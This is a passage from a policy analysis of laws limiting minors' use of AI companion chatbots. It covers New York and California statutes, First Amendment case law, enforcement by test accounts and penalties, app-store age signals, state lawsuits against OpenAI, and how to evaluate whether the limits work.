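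Newsom said at the signing that parents "can't compete with the engineering". Most parents of companion users know nothing about the product, but a default that the company has to apply still protects their children.

### The case against them

Vague wording is a serious problem for New York's law. The text doesn't define flattery or say when a chatbot's answer becomes a personal opinion. "That's a good first paragraph" could be flattery, a personal opinion, or useful feedback on an essay. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue rules to clarify this, but companies have little time before January.

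Critics also object to checks on adults. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which responds to an earlier version of the bill, argues that the text contradicts itself. That version defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but it also requires the company to check everyone's age before offering the barred features, which makes the definition almost irrelevant. Supporters would say this is deliberate, since a law that depended on actual knowledge would reward companies for not finding out users' ages.

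The Business Council adds that companies might withdraw educational tools, which would hurt students who can't afford a tutor. Companies might do this, but the law doesn't require it. Minors may still use a chatbot for homework if it drops the twelve features, and a tool that can only discuss algebra may be exempt. The objection is stronger against the GUARD Act, under which a teenager could lose access to the whole product.

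ITIF thinks legislators are copying age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media law, where it considers them ineffective. It counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork of state laws that would burden companies while doing little for children. The burden would be heaviest for small firms, which is also an argument for a single federal standard. ITIF prefers parental controls, but these have critics too. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that another federal bill would impose one approach to parenting on every household.

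But the industry is divided. OpenAI, which had earlier proposed a chatbot ballot measure with Common Sense Media, supported Adam's Law. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft unless legislators made it less prescriptive. OpenAI's support doesn't show that the costs are small, because a large company may accept rules that it helped shape and that its smaller rivals find expensive.

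### Why a chatbot is not a cigarette in law

Selling a cigarette communicates nothing, so a state that bars the sale to minors needs only a reasonable purpose. The First Amendment to the American constitution makes it much harder for the government to restrict speech. Courts apply one of three tests, depending on the kind of law:

| Test | What the government must show | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
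| Rational basis | The law has some reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose | Ordinary products, such as cigarettes |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law serves an important purpose and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary | Rules that affect speech regardless of its content |
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means | Rules that single out speech for its content |

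Judges have not decided which test applies to chatbots. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, the judge said in May 2025 that she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled without a final ruling on the question.

A state could argue that a companion's messages are nobody's speech, because no person wrote or approved them and software has no constitutional rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a company is still expressing itself once it leaves decisions about content to an AI.

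The argument from users' rights is probably stronger. People have a right to read as well as to write, and a teenager who asks a chatbot about religion or sexuality is seeking ideas, whether or not a person wrote the reply. She also expresses herself in her own messages. A court could accept that the chatbot has no rights and still rule that the state can't cut off the conversation without a good reason.

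### What the Supreme Court decided about pornography

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that requires a website to check visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. A trade association for the adult industry argued that the checks would deter adults from viewing lawful material. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned as follows:

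1. States may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene by the standards for minors, even if adults have a right to see it.
2. The power to set an age limit includes the power to require proof of age, as states do for alcohol and tobacco.
3. Adults have no right to see such material without proving their age, so the burden on them is only incidental.
4. Intermediate scrutiny therefore applies, and the Texas law passes.

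Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, because the law singles out speech by its content and makes that speech harder for adults to reach. She thought Texas might win even under that test if it could show that a less restrictive law would not work as well.

The ruling should help states that want to keep companions from having explicit sexual conversations with minors. It also makes it hard to argue that every online age check is unconstitutional. But its reasoning depends on minors having no right to see the material being restricted. Most of what a companion writes is different. It might comfort a teenager after an argument, discuss a novel or play a dragon in a story. If minors have a right to such conversations, the ruling's reasoning doesn't cover an age check that keeps them out, because the check would no longer just enforce a valid limit.

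An earlier case, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), is a worse precedent for states. The court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state can't create a new category of speech forbidden to children just because legislators think that speech is harmful. It rejected California's studies linking violent games to aggression because they showed correlation but didn't prove causation. The evidence that companions cause dependence or loneliness has the same weakness, so a state would struggle to justify a ban on those grounds if strict scrutiny applied. It would have a stronger case with evidence about sexual messages and encouragement of self-harm.

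States can argue that *Brown* doesn't apply to AI companions. A video game is a finished work that is much the same for every player, whereas a companion responds to an individual child, remembers what she confides and may pressure her to keep talking. A judge might see this as conduct within a relationship, closer to a manipulative adult's behaviour than to the contents of a book. The argument is plausible but untested, and it supports restrictions on specific manipulative tactics better than restrictions on companions as a whole.

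### Which rules are most likely to survive

The New York, California and Senate texts each provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. Their individual rules therefore matter more than their labels.

| Rule for minors | State's best argument | Challenger's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| No sexually explicit conversations | *Paxton* allows states to keep such material from minors | The wording may also catch literature or sex education |
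| No claims to be human | States may forbid companies to deceive customers | A fictional character deceives nobody who chose to play along |
| Limits on time, notifications and memory | They apply whatever the conversation is about | Two hours a day restricts a great deal of lawful speech |
| No flattery, opinions or emotional appeals | They are manipulative features of a product | The state is choosing which opinions and feelings a text may express, in vague terms |
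| No companions at all | A simulated relationship is a product, not a message | Narrower laws could prevent the worst harm |

By these arguments, much of Adam's Law has a reasonable chance of surviving in court, since parents can change its defaults, which resemble rules about product design. New York's ban on opinions looks much weaker. A challenger to the GUARD Act could also point to New York and California as proof that less restrictive laws are available. The Act's defenders would then need to show that those laws don't work, and there will be little evidence either way for some years.

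Letting companies skip age checks could also create legal problems. If companies gave everyone the children's version, adults would lose access to lawful speech. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect limited adults to reading what was fit for children. A state could reply that the companies chose this outcome instead of checking ages, but that argument is less convincing if the checks are expensive or intrusive.

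Mandatory notices raise a separate issue because the Constitution also limits the government's power to make companies speak. A requirement to disclose that a chatbot is AI would probably survive in court because the statement is plainly true. Mandatory warnings about health effects are easier to challenge if the science is disputed.

### The first lawsuits

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged the New York or California chatbot laws in court. Their main provisions haven't taken effect, and companies that hope for a federal law may prefer to wait. New York's law is more likely to be challenged first because it takes effect sooner and uses vaguer terms.

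NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York on 13 November over a similar law, which requires mental health warnings on social media platforms. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes the law as forcing websites to speak for the state. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court had already blocked a similar measure in Colorado. If a court blocks the New York warnings too, legislators will have reason to keep chatbot notices short and factual.

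Later that month, Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, reported another NetChoice suit against New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive social media feeds for minors. This case could affect chatbots more directly, because New York's chatbot law takes its approved methods of age assurance from the same part of the state code. A NetChoice victory wouldn't automatically end age checks for chatbots, because if the borrowed rules aren't in force, companies must use any reasonable method that meets the chatbot law's own requirements. But a ruling that such checks burden adults too heavily would give opponents of the chatbot law a precedent to cite.

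## Which enforcement designs matter most?

A regulator can test a chatbot company far more often than an inspector can visit a shop, so finding the services that let minors in should be fairly easy. Making them stop is harder, especially when they are small or foreign. The most promising approach combines frequent tests and quick penalties with a safer version of the product for everyone who hasn't proved they are an adult.

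### Who carries the duty

Tobacco and alcohol laws put the main duty on sellers, and fairly good evidence supports this. Inspections with penalties get most shops to refuse minors, whereas the evidence for punishing minors is mixed. The case for making sellers responsible is stronger online, because a chatbot company runs every conversation and there are far fewer companies than shops. A California legislative analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, with new ones appearing constantly. Parents can help, but most parents of companion users don't know about the product, and some help their children get round age checks.

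Legislators are also giving duties to gatekeepers, the companies through which users reach many services. From 1 January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act will require operating systems to send apps an age signal. It works in four steps:

1. The person who sets up a phone or computer enters the birth date or age of its main user.
2. The operating system converts this into an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or 18 and over.
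3. When someone downloads and launches an app, its developer must request the bracket from the operating system or app store.
4. The developer must rely mainly on this bracket unless it has "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different.

The deadline for devices and apps already in use is 1 July 2027, according to Orrick, a law firm that tracks such laws. A developer that receives an age signal is legally treated as knowing the user's age, so it can't escape its duties by ignoring the signal. Fines are up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

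*AB 1856* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend the Act, gives the reasons for this design. Minors can easily lie when an app asks for a birth date, and uploading ID to dozens of companies puts sensitive documents at risk. With an age signal, a family enters the age once and each app receives only the bracket.

This design is weak because nobody checks the age a user enters. A 15-year-old who sets up a phone as an adult needs to lie only once, and every app then receives the same wrong age. The Act protects operating systems and app stores from liability for wrong age signals if they try in good faith to comply. Every company could therefore obey the law while the 15-year-old talked to an AI companion meant for adults.

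Browsers are another gap. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) noted that the original Act seemed to cover only downloaded apps. Under the amended version, a company that learns a user's age through its app must also apply that age on its website. An April draft would have required browsers to pass the signal to some websites, but Orrick's summary of the final law lists no duty for browsers, so a teenager who never installs the app may avoid the signal.

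Texas and Utah chose a stricter model that requires app stores to verify ages and obtain parental consent. Large technology companies that had opposed those laws reportedly supported California's compromise (*FAQ Digital Age Assurance Act California Youth Safety on the Internet*, 2025). The Texas law covers every app, and a federal judge blocked it in December 2025, comparing it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. An appeals court let Texas enforce the law from late May 2026 while it considered the case, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026). The Supreme Court gave no reasons, so its refusal is little indication of whether the law will survive.

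A narrower duty on app stores might be easier to defend. The Motion Picture Association wanted developers to be able to tell app stores to block downloads by minors. The California committee objected that many developers would use this to avoid their duties to children, who would then lose valuable apps. That objection is much weaker for a product that minors may not legally use. If Congress passed the GUARD Act, app stores could block downloads of AI companions on phones registered to minors without checking the age of people who download other apps, such as weather apps.

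Tobacco and alcohol laws offer only weak evidence about age signals. The closest precedent is laws that help retailers detect fake ID, which had the strongest association with fewer drinking young drivers in fatal crashes. But those laws help sellers check official documents, whereas California's signal passes on an age that someone typed in. A sensible rule would require a service to accept the signal when a phone reports that the user is a minor, but to get better evidence before giving a supposed adult the full product. New York already treats self-declared ages this way.

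### Finding the services that let minors in

Suppose a seller lets in one minor in five. An inspector who sends a single tester to a shop each year has a 20% chance of catching it. A regulator that opens 20 test accounts with a chatbot service has a much better chance of seeing at least one succeed:

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 98.8%

Inspecting one shop 20 times a year would cost about $7,200, at the American average of about $360 per inspection. Opening 20 accounts every month on each of 100 companion apps would take 24,000 tests a year. The Food and Drug Administration carried out roughly four times that many tobacco shop inspections a year when its programme began.

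But a regulator shouldn't penalise a company for a single failure, because even a good age check sometimes makes mistakes. The table compares a careless service with one that lets in only one in 50 minors.

| Share of minors the service lets in | Chance of failing one test | Chance of failing at least one of 20 | Chance of failing at least three of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 98.8% | 79% |
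| 2% | 2% | 33% | 0.7% |

A threshold of three failures would catch most careless services and almost never punish a careful one. Estimating a service's failure rate takes more test accounts. If four of 20 get in, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. If 100 of 500 get in, the range narrows to about 17% to 24%.

These calculations assume that each test is independent, which is doubtful for software. An age check may fail only when a teenager uses an older sister's face, and 20 selfies of testers' own faces would never reveal this. Testers would need to vary their ages, appearance, devices and the lies they tell, keep some accounts for weeks, and keep the company from recognising them as testers. Supervised minors could take the selfies and adults could then take over the accounts, so that no child sees harmful material.

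One of the strongest findings from tobacco is that inspections improve compliance, and this probably applies to large chatbot companies too. But better compliance may not reduce use, just as it didn't in the Massachusetts trial.

Independent audits can find problems that test accounts miss, such as a company taking no action when its system identifies a user as a minor. California's audits, which start in 2029, have two limitations. First, the full report is confidential, so the public gets only a high-level summary, and the attorney general can request the report only for cause. Second, in the text on GovBuddy, the audit rules apply only to companies that admit minors. A company that says it bars them must publish a general description of its age checks, but no auditor has to verify that they work.

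Companies should also have to publish their failure rates, including how often they class minors as adults and adults as minors. The regulator would have to specify the test, since companies could otherwise choose easy cases, just as states could improve their tobacco figures by using younger testers. Publishing the rates costs little and might by itself improve compliance, as some shops may have improved after hearing their own test results.

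### How certain and how large the penalty is

A company's expected penalty is the chance of being penalized multiplied by the size of the penalty. New York allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but the New York State Senate's text doesn't specify whether violations are counted per child, per conversation or per message. How they are counted could matter more than the dollar figure.

Suppose a shop sells ten packets of cigarettes a week to minors and makes $2 on each, which comes to $1,040 a year. An inspector visits once a year, has a 20% chance of catching the shop, and fines it $1,000 if caught. Suppose also that a chatbot company earns $10 a year from each of 10,000 minors in New York, and that each year there is a 10% chance that the attorney general takes it to court and wins. These figures are invented, except New York's maximum penalty and the 20% chance of detection.

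| Case | Penalty if punished | Expected penalty per year | Profit from minors per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | $1,000 | $200 | $1,040 |
| Chatbot company, court counts four failed test accounts | $100,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Same company, court counts every minor | $250 million | $25 million | $100,000 |
| Same company, but it has only $200,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

In this example, the shop profits from breaking the law. The chatbot company does too, unless the court counts each minor as a separate violation and the company can pay. These estimates of the expected penalties are probably too high, because courts would rarely impose the maximum. California's law is clearer because it sets the penalty per affected child, at up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Negligently admitting the same 10,000 minors could cost the company up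 to $50 million.

A more certain penalty could work without such enormous sums. If the company had to pay $25,000 for each failed test, a round of 20 tests would cost it $100,000 on average, equal to its entire annual profit from minors. Monthly rounds would cost it $1.2 million a year. This fits the advice from alcohol research to let agencies impose penalties without a criminal trial. It is uncertain how well that advice carries over, since a rich company might treat the fines as a business expense, so repeated failures should bring much larger penalties.

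New York's attorney general has to go to court instead. The remedies are powerful and include making the company give up its profits from the violation and destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The attorney general can also sue before a violation if one seems imminent. But court cases are slow, as Australia's regulator has found with its social media law, and a company may keep admitting minors for years while it argues about what the law means.

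### Small and foreign companies

Higher fines can't solve every problem, as the last row of the table shows. A company with $200,000 can lose no more than that, whether the maximum fine is $1 million or $1 billion. New York's law covers companies outside the state, and courts can make related companies share liability if they structured themselves to avoid it. Neither rule helps if the company has no money, or has it only in a country that won't enforce an American judgment.

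Gatekeepers can sometimes reach such companies. An app store can remove the app, a search engine can stop listing its website, and a payment firm can cut off its income. There is a partial precedent in tobacco, where card companies and couriers dropped online sellers, though not always reliably. Someone therefore has to check that gatekeepers keep their promises. Removal seems more likely to work against an app that depends on subscriptions than against one a hobbyist runs for free.

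Australia already has a power of this kind for a different product. eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites used mainly to make fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The power comes from the digital duty of care law that Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* describes an amendment that the lower house made before the bill passed. It requires services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, but doesn't forbid children to use chatbots.

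Blocking a companion app would do more harm than blocking an app for making fake nudes, because adults may lawfully use companions. Users with a VPN could still reach the website, and others might move to an even less visible service. Regulators should therefore start with a warning and a deadline, which may be enough for some companies, as the responses to eSafety's notices suggest. Removing the app from the app store makes more sense when a service ignores a formal order, and the store should restore the app once the service complies.

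### Public enforcement or private lawsuits

Legislators can also let injured users enforce the rules by suing for compensation under tort law, the part of civil law that covers wrongful injuries. Lawrence, Frischmann and Sholkoff (2025), in *Tort Liability for Failure to Age Gate*, argue that companies should be liable for harm to minors if they didn't take reasonable steps to identify them. "Age gating" here means applying different rules by age, so a company could meet the duty by keeping minors out or giving them safer settings.

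Their argument has several parts:

- American courts already decide whether companies took reasonable care, so the claim needs little new law.
- It can avoid Section 230, the federal law that often protects online services from liability for content that users post.
- It reduces First Amendment problems, presumably because the complaint is about a missing safeguard instead of particular words.
- Courts are harder for the industry to lobby than legislatures.
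- Companies stay free to experiment with different safeguards.

Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that liability can lead to too little enforcement or too much. For AI companions, too little seems more likely in most cases. A family has to prove that the company's failure caused the injury, which is very hard when the harm is loneliness or dependence. The company must also have enough money to pay damages. But a few sympathetic cases could produce damages so large that cautious companies withdraw useful products. The Business Council of New York State warned of "unquantifiable litigation risk" when New York's bill included private suits. The final text leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

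Alcohol research offers only weak evidence about private liability. Laws that let people sue bars and shops over harm done by customers seemed to help only slightly, but chatbot companies may respond to lawsuits differently.

California takes a middle course. Its first companion law lets injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation, according to ZwillGen. Under Adam's Law, a child must show actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Children can sue over violations of the safeguards for minors whom a company admits as users, but not over a company's failure to determine age. A family whose child got past a weak age check would therefore need another legal basis to sue over the check, such as the tort claim that Lawrence and colleagues propose.

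State governments can sue without waiting for an injured family to do so. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and designing it to win users' trust by being agreeable and seeming compassionate. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

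These suits rely on consumer protection laws that long predate chatbots. Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors. Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach says it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of more than 150 bills haven't had a committee vote (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Florida's earlier suit is closer to a claim for failure to age gate. KEYT reports that it alleges free ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism". It is doubtful that this is still accurate, since OpenAI now predicts users' ages.

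State lawsuits accusing OpenAI of misleading its customers avoid part of the problem that families face, because the state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Such lawsuits can also lead to large settlements. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to end claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But a company accused of misleading people might settle by giving clearer warnings, which would do little to keep minors out. These lawsuits also tend to target the largest companies, while many companion apps are small.

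Public enforcement should therefore handle ordinary violations, which regulators can find with tests and punish without proving injury. Private lawsuits work better for serious injuries, where they can compensate families and reveal internal documents.

### A safer version for minors who get through

Some minors will get past any age check. Safer settings work as a second barrier only if they apply to everyone who hasn't shown that they are an adult. If a company applied them only to users it knows are minors, a 14-year-old whom the system classes as an adult would get the adult version.

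Suppose 100 minors try to open an account and each would suffer one unit of harm from the full product. The age check stops 70 of them. If the other 30 get the full product, 30 units of harm remain. Now suppose that the service starts everyone on a version that is half as harmful and requires a stronger check for romance and other adult features. If 20 of the 30 never pass the stronger check and 10 pass it with someone else's ID, the total is

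(20 × 0.5) + (10 × 1) = 20

so the second barrier removes a third of the remaining harm. These figures are invented, and they leave out any harm to the 70 who went elsewhere.

This approach is also easier on adults. Someone who wants help with a cover letter wouldn't need to prove their age, and only those who wanted the riskier features would take the stronger check. New York's law works roughly this way, though its list of barred features is so broad that many ordinary users may need the check. California lets companies apply the children's protections to everyone instead of checking ages. But under California's law, a company that bars minors doesn't have to provide most of those protections, so a minor who gets in anyway could get the full adult product.

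Tobacco offers little precedent for giving a safer version of a chatbot to users whose age is in doubt, because shops have no safer cigarette to sell to customers whose age they doubt. The very low blood alcohol limits for young drivers are a rough parallel, since they try to reduce harm among those who drink anyway, but they are weak evidence about chatbots. The better argument is that many minors have got through online age checks so far, and age prediction has missed some who said they were 13.

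A safer version might attract minors who would not otherwise have used an AI companion, and companies might call it safe even if its crisis support often fails. Regulators should therefore also test this version by checking how it responds to a user who seems to be 14 and in trouble.

### Finding out whether the limit works

Researchers still disagree about what the drinking age achieved, and Australia's social media law left them without a comparison group. Legislators could do better with AI companions by planning the evaluation before the law takes effect.

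Researchers first need a baseline survey, because they can't measure what minors were doing before the law once it has taken effect. New York's rules start on 1 January 2027, which leaves only a few weeks to survey teenagers there. In California, researchers have until July. The six months between the two dates allow a useful comparison of the two states, though companies may change their products nationwide or comply early. Researchers could also compare both states with those that have no such laws.

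Samples have to be large because few minors use companions. Suppose a limit cut monthly use from 10% of teenagers to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, a simple comparison would need roughly

16 × 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,300

teenagers in each of two groups. Australia's follow-up survey of 803 children would be far too small.

Staggered start dates would produce better evidence if the regulator set the order at random. For example, it could start monthly tests on a random half of 100 companion apps in January and on the other half in July. In June, researchers could use their own test accounts to check all 100 apps. If the apps already being tested let in fewer minors, the monthly tests were probably working. The delay is easy to justify if the regulator couldn't start with every app at once.

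This design would show whether testing improves compliance, but not whether minors are better off, because they can move between apps. Measuring that would require regions to start at different times, again in random order. Researchers could then compare harm across regions using surveys and hospital and school records. Legislators may dislike giving some children protection later than others, but this already happens whenever one state acts before another.

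Usage logs could fill some of the gaps in surveys. Companies should report how many people attempted an age check, how many passed, how many tried again and how many appealed. New York requires companies to delete information from age checks and forbids other uses of it, but they could probably still report totals that identify nobody. Companies should also report how use is distributed. OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but a small group could still be spending hours on it. Because company logs don't identify minors who pass as adults, researchers would still need records from teenagers' own phones.

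### An order of priority

A government with limited money and political support should put these measures in roughly the following order:

1. **Test accounts and quick penalties.** Tobacco evidence gives the strongest support to this combination, and it puts no direct burden on adults. Tests without penalties would probably achieve little, since online tobacco sellers often ignored warning letters.
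2. **A safer version for everyone not shown to be an adult.** This protects minors who get past the age check and gives them less reason to look for an obscure app. It ranks below testing because a company that nobody tests can simply leave the safeguards out.
3. **Removal by gatekeepers.** App stores and payment firms may be the only way to reach companies that can't pay a fine. But removal takes the product from adults too, so it should follow a failed test and an ignored order.
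4. **Age signals from devices.** These are cheap, reveal little about the user and should catch many younger children whose parents set up their phones. They rank lower because nobody verifies them, and they would do most harm if companies could treat an adult signal as proof.
5. **Private lawsuits.** They can compensate families and punish terrible failures, but they come after the injury and are a poor way to catch routine violations.

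Penalties for minors don't belong on the list, because the evidence for them is mixed and they could discourage a teenager from asking for help. Baseline surveys have to come before all five measures, although they don't protect anyone by themselves. If the surveys later show that minors do better without any AI companions, stricter age checks should rank above safer versions of the companions.
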